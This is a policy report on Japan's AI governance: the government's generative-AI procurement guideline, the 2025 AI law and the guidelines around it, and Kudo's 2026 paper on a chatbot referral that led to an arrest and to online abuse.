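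The report notes that Japan had no procurement guidelines specifically for AI and recommends writing some, partly because, as Kudo argues, private companies could use them too. It also advises the government to limit the burden of transparency requirements so that many companies can bid. It recommends caution about automatically accepting AI results that could seriously affect people's rights, giving the example of a Michigan system that wrongly accused 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. For people wrongly denied public services, it cites the existing constitutional guarantee of due process and the Administrative Procedure Act.

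The guideline followed on 27 May 2025. According to the Digital Agency's summary, the first edition covered only AI that generates text. Each ministry had to appoint a chief AI officer, and officials received checklists for writing specifications and contracts. The current version, the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), dates from 12 June 2026 and took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*. It also covers speech and images.

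Version 2.0 also links the Social Principles to day-to-day administration. Its stated aim is to realise their three underlying values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Ministries have to comply with the guideline, although it is not a statute. It does not bind suppliers directly, so officials have to secure their cooperation through tenders, contracts and supervision. This is essentially the mechanism Kudo described to METI in 2022.

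Ministries assess risk by looking at how serious an error would be, who will use the system, and whether an official checks the output. For instance, automatic email replies that no human checks count as high risk. The chief AI officer reports projects that are probably high-risk to an advisory board of experts and officials. The board gives advice, but the chief AI officer makes the final decision on the risk level. In Canada, by comparison, the public can see the results of each assessment.

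The government's rules on incidents are fairly close to what Kudo requested. Ministries report serious problems with generative AI to the board, which advises on how to prevent a recurrence. The guideline only partly meets her request for rules built on concrete cases. It grades each use separately and gives three short examples, but it does not set detailed requirements for systems that do not generate content, and it excludes systems that handle sensitive information on public order. It therefore does not cover much of the profiling that worried governments before generative AI. Because it covers only one kind of technology, it is also not the general reform of purchasing that she proposed.

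The guideline would not cover the nursery software, because the software ranks applications rather than generating text, speech or images, and because the buyer is a city. The guideline applies to national ministries, and local governments need only consult it "as necessary". If the city used the guideline's risk test anyway, the software would probably count as high-risk, because a mistake could seriously affect a family and the city would need to be able to explain it.

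## Japan's AI law and Kudo's 2026 paper on people who consult chatbots

On 27 May 2025, the day the procurement guideline appeared, a committee of Japan's Upper House adopted a resolution on the AI bill that followed from the Panel on AI Systems. The government promulgated the law on 4 June. The law has been in full force since 1 September 2025, according to *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026), a fact sheet from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI).

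### A law without penalties

Most of the law's 28 articles concern the government. According to the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), the government must write a basic plan, issue guidelines, support research and train specialists. The law also creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet.

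Under Article 7, businesses should "endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. The second duty is worded more strongly, but neither carries a penalty. Citizens should try to learn about AI and to cooperate as well.

The "basic principles" in Article 3 deal mainly with research capacity, industrial competitiveness, planning and international cooperation. One of them states that improper use of AI could lead to crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement, and calls for transparency and other necessary measures. Shimpo had suggested in 2020 that Japan write AI principles into a basic law. Japan now has a law of roughly that kind, but it does not mention the Social Principles of 2019 or contain the words "dignity", "fairness" or "accountability".

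Article 16 comes closest to enforcement. It has the government analyse cases in which someone has infringed people's rights by using AI for wrongful purposes or in inappropriate ways, consider countermeasures, and give companies guidance or advice. If an employer's hiring software marked women down, officials could study the case and advise the employer, but this law would not let them fine the company or ban the software. A rejected applicant would have to rely on other laws.

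The Upper House committee tried to fill some of these gaps with a resolution, which is a political request and does not change the law. The committee asked the government to base AI research and use on the Social Principles and to treat respect for human dignity as the main premise. It also asked the government to look for effective measures against companies that ignore advice, and to consider risk-based regulation if existing laws and guidelines cannot handle new dangers. It wanted the body advising the headquarters to include people with knowledge of ELSI. But it warned against burdening companies with heavy demands for information.

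### Where the 2019 principles went

The principles survive mainly in the documents around the law.

| Document | Use of the Social Principles | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI law, June 2025 | Does not name them | Binding, but without penalties |
| Government guideline, 19 December 2025 | Names them as its basis and lists ten elements | Voluntary |
| AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2, 31 March 2026 | Adopts their three values and builds on their principles | Voluntary |
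| Second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 (draft text) | Aims to realise their ideals but plans to re-examine them | Directs government policy |

The link is closest in the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), which the government issued in December under Article 13 of the law. The seven principles of 2019 become the guideline's ten elements if the principle of fairness, accountability and transparency is counted as three and safety is added.

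Under the guideline, each organisation should choose measures that suit its size, its role and the risks, so there is no single standard for proper conduct. Transparency applies "within the limits of what is necessary and technically feasible", and accountability applies within reasonable limits. These qualifications make it easy for a company to decide that it has done enough.

Some of the advice is nevertheless more demanding than before. MIC's 2017 draft did not envisage disclosure of training data. Under the new guideline, companies should answer requests about such data as far as possible, and discuss the request even if the data are a trade secret. They should also tell users about a system's limits, warn them that its output may be unreliable and give them someone to contact. The guideline mentions AI's environmental burden, which Hatakeyama and Oiso had found missing from the older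 MIC texts. It does not give people a right to challenge a decision, the other main omission they identified.

In a notice of 3 March 2026, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to pass the guideline on to its members. A hospital might therefore hear about it from its own association rather than from a regulator, but the notice doesn't show that any hospital changed what it does.

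Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and METI published the first version of the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, before the law, merging the two MIC guidelines with METI's governance guidelines. Their overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), dates version 1.2 to 31 March 2026. The guidelines' basic philosophy consists of the three values underlying the Social Principles. The ministries reorganised the principles, building on the 2019 text and drawing on the OECD principles and other foreign documents.

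The ministries kept to soft law because, they argue, legislation lags behind technology and detailed rules could hold back innovation. They warn that companies that behave poorly may lose business. The new version also defines AI agents, which act with some autonomy to reach a goal, and "physical AI", which acts in the real world through machinery.

More guidance has not necessarily made the principles easier to apply. At a METI committee meeting in November 2025, the opening speaker said the business guidelines were an important supplement that put the law's policy into practice, but had become too long. The committee planned to make them easier to use, clarify ambiguous terms and add examples.

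The cabinet approved the second basic plan on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). The government had adopted the first in December 2025 and intends to revise the plan every year for now. The first policy principle in the draft that went to the headquarters shortly before approval is to promote innovation and deal with risk together, so as to realise the ideals of the Social Principles, which are now seven years old. A later passage commits the government to considering what form the Social Principles should take in a society that AI is restructuring, and which judgments people should keep for themselves.

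The draft also provides for quicker use of Article 16, constant review of the law, and more public advice desks for people harmed by AI. Companies would get help setting up their own complaints procedures. A week before the cabinet's decision, the government announced a council to overhaul the legal framework for AI, as reported in Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). The government may therefore add the penalties the law now lacks, though none of these plans commits it to doing so.

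Kudo helped to prepare the law as a member of the Panel on AI Systems, but she is not on the available lists for the committees that worked on the later guidelines. She is not a member of METI's committee on the business guidelines, according to 経済産業省's *第 9回 AI事業者ガイドライン 検討会 委員名簿*. The Cabinet Office's minutes for the 5 December 2025 meeting of the expert panel that advises the headquarters list Matsuo and Murakami as present, but not Kudo. She is also absent from the attendance list in 総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), which shows Sudoh and Hirano still leading MIC's conference. These last two records list only those who attended, so Kudo could be a member who missed the meeting.

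### From a chatbot to the police and the press

Kudo published *AI相談・通報・事件報道をめぐる論点整理*, number 70 in the Osaka centre's ELSI NOTE series, on 29 May 2026, almost nine months after the AI law came fully into force. This paper on AI and public institutions is about what can happen to someone who asks a chatbot for help in dealing with violence at home, and it does not mention the law.

The paper starts from a case earlier that week. According to the press reports Kudo cites, a young person consulted a chatbot, which suggested contacting a child guidance centre, a public office that handles suspected child abuse. The young person phoned the centre, which informed the police, reportedly without asking what the caller wanted. The police arrested a well-known parent on suspicion of assault.

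The first news reports appeared about three and a half hours after the centre had contacted the police. By then the police had released the parent, who resigned from a prominent post the next day. Social media users speculated about the family and attacked the parent and the caller. Some accused the caller of making too much of a family quarrel, while others blamed the chatbot or the centre. The caller reportedly had not expected the police to come and asked people to stop the abuse. Kudo stresses that the facts were not yet established when she wrote.

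Kudo sees real benefits in chatbots for victims of domestic violence, who often find it hard to decide whether to report the abuse, especially if someone has been controlling them psychologically. They may blame themselves and hesitate to tell anyone. A chatbot feels anonymous and takes less courage than a phone call, so it could help them recognise abuse earlier and find support. This is plausible, but Kudo presents it as a possibility and gives no figures on how many people reach help this way.

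People risk losing control of what happens next. A caller who thinks they are only asking for advice may set off an arrest. Kudo argues that people have a right to know what may follow, including that a centre may work with the police or act against their wishes to keep them safe. She rejects having chatbots give longer warnings, because someone in crisis who already feels guilty might read them and decide not to call. She proposes explaining the consequences in stages instead, so that people learn what they need to know without being frightened off at the start.

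Kudo describes the child guidance centre's problem as a trade-off between two errors. In a false negative, officials believe a victim who says nothing serious is wrong, and the abuse continues. In a false positive, they treat a non-urgent case as dangerous, and the family suffers consequences such as public punishment. She does not say that this case was a false positive.

Kudo thinks officials should first concentrate on avoiding false negatives, because physical injury and long-term trauma may be irreversible. A victim's assurance that all is well may also come from fear, guilt or dependence on the abuser. Once the person is safe, officials should check the facts, ask what the person wants, explain what they have done and offer psychological care. Otherwise the caller may be left alone with the thought that they destroyed the family or made a parent lose their job. Others who hear about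 this may decide not to ask for help.

Kudo accepts that reporting the arrest was in the public interest, but she objects that unconfirmed information circulated in a way that invited abuse. She does not claim that the police leaked this case, but she notes that leaks are common and that public punishment often begins before any legal proceedings. She wants news organisations to reconsider how they handle information from investigations, especially when a story could hurt the person who sought help, and to correct the first impression if later facts contradict it.

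She is wary of hiding suspects' names. That might protect families, but it is harder to check whether the police are using their powers properly if nobody knows whom they have arrested. She would rather teach the public that an arrest is not a conviction and do more about online abuse. Those measures would take time and would not have helped this caller.

Kudo ends by recalling a 2025 paper she wrote with Kishimoto about press coverage of AI systems for assessing child abuse. They found that people used AI as a scapegoat, which drew attention away from human responsibility for decisions. In the new case, too, she thinks many of the problems have little to do with AI.

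### Would AI principles have helped?

The ethical codes Kudo cites in the paper are those of the Japanese press and broadcasters, which she notes have bodies to review complaints or past coverage. She cites no AI principles, so the following comparison with the AI documents is this report's own.

Under the Guidelines for Business, companies should give users timely information that helps them choose, which fits her idea of explaining things in stages. Under the December guideline, providers should explain an AI system's limits. In the reported case, though, the chatbot pointed the caller to a suitable public service, but the caller lacked information about how that service works with the police. A company could follow both documents carefully and still not provide that information.

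The documents also do not govern what a child guidance centre, a police force or a newspaper does when it is not using AI. Article 16 of the law covers harm from wrongful purposes or inappropriate methods, and a sensible referral seems to involve neither. Kudo follows the person through each institution, and so finds problems that checking the chatbot alone would miss.

### The duty to report suspected abuse

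One objection to Kudo's proposals is that child protection cannot depend on the caller's consent. Japan's Child Abuse Prevention Act requires everyone to notify the authorities if they find a child who appears to have been abused. An abuser could pressure a child into withdrawing a complaint, and a centre that waited for permission might leave the child in danger.

Kudo largely avoids this objection because she puts safety first and asks about the person's wishes only afterwards. Her proposals would not stop a centre from calling the police in an emergency. She also notes that centres contact the police when they judge a case to be urgent, so officials still have to use judgment after someone has notified them. Better fact-finding at that stage could prevent some false positives, although an official on the telephone may have little time for it.

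The harder question is when to tell callers about the police. Kudo says that callers have a right to know the possible consequences, but that too much explanation at the start could deter them. She does not specify what the chatbot should say and what the centre should add. For instance, the chatbot could mention that the centre may act to protect the caller, and the centre could explain the role of the police before asking for details. Some callers would then hang up. If the centre explained this later, more would stay on the line, but they would have shared details before knowing what that might lead to.

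Kudo offers no evidence on how many people early warnings would deter, or how many stay silent after seeing what happened to someone else, so it is hard to say at what point the explanation should come. Care after the intervention is easier to defend because it does not delay protection. But it could come too late to prevent the publicity, since in this case the news was out the same evening.
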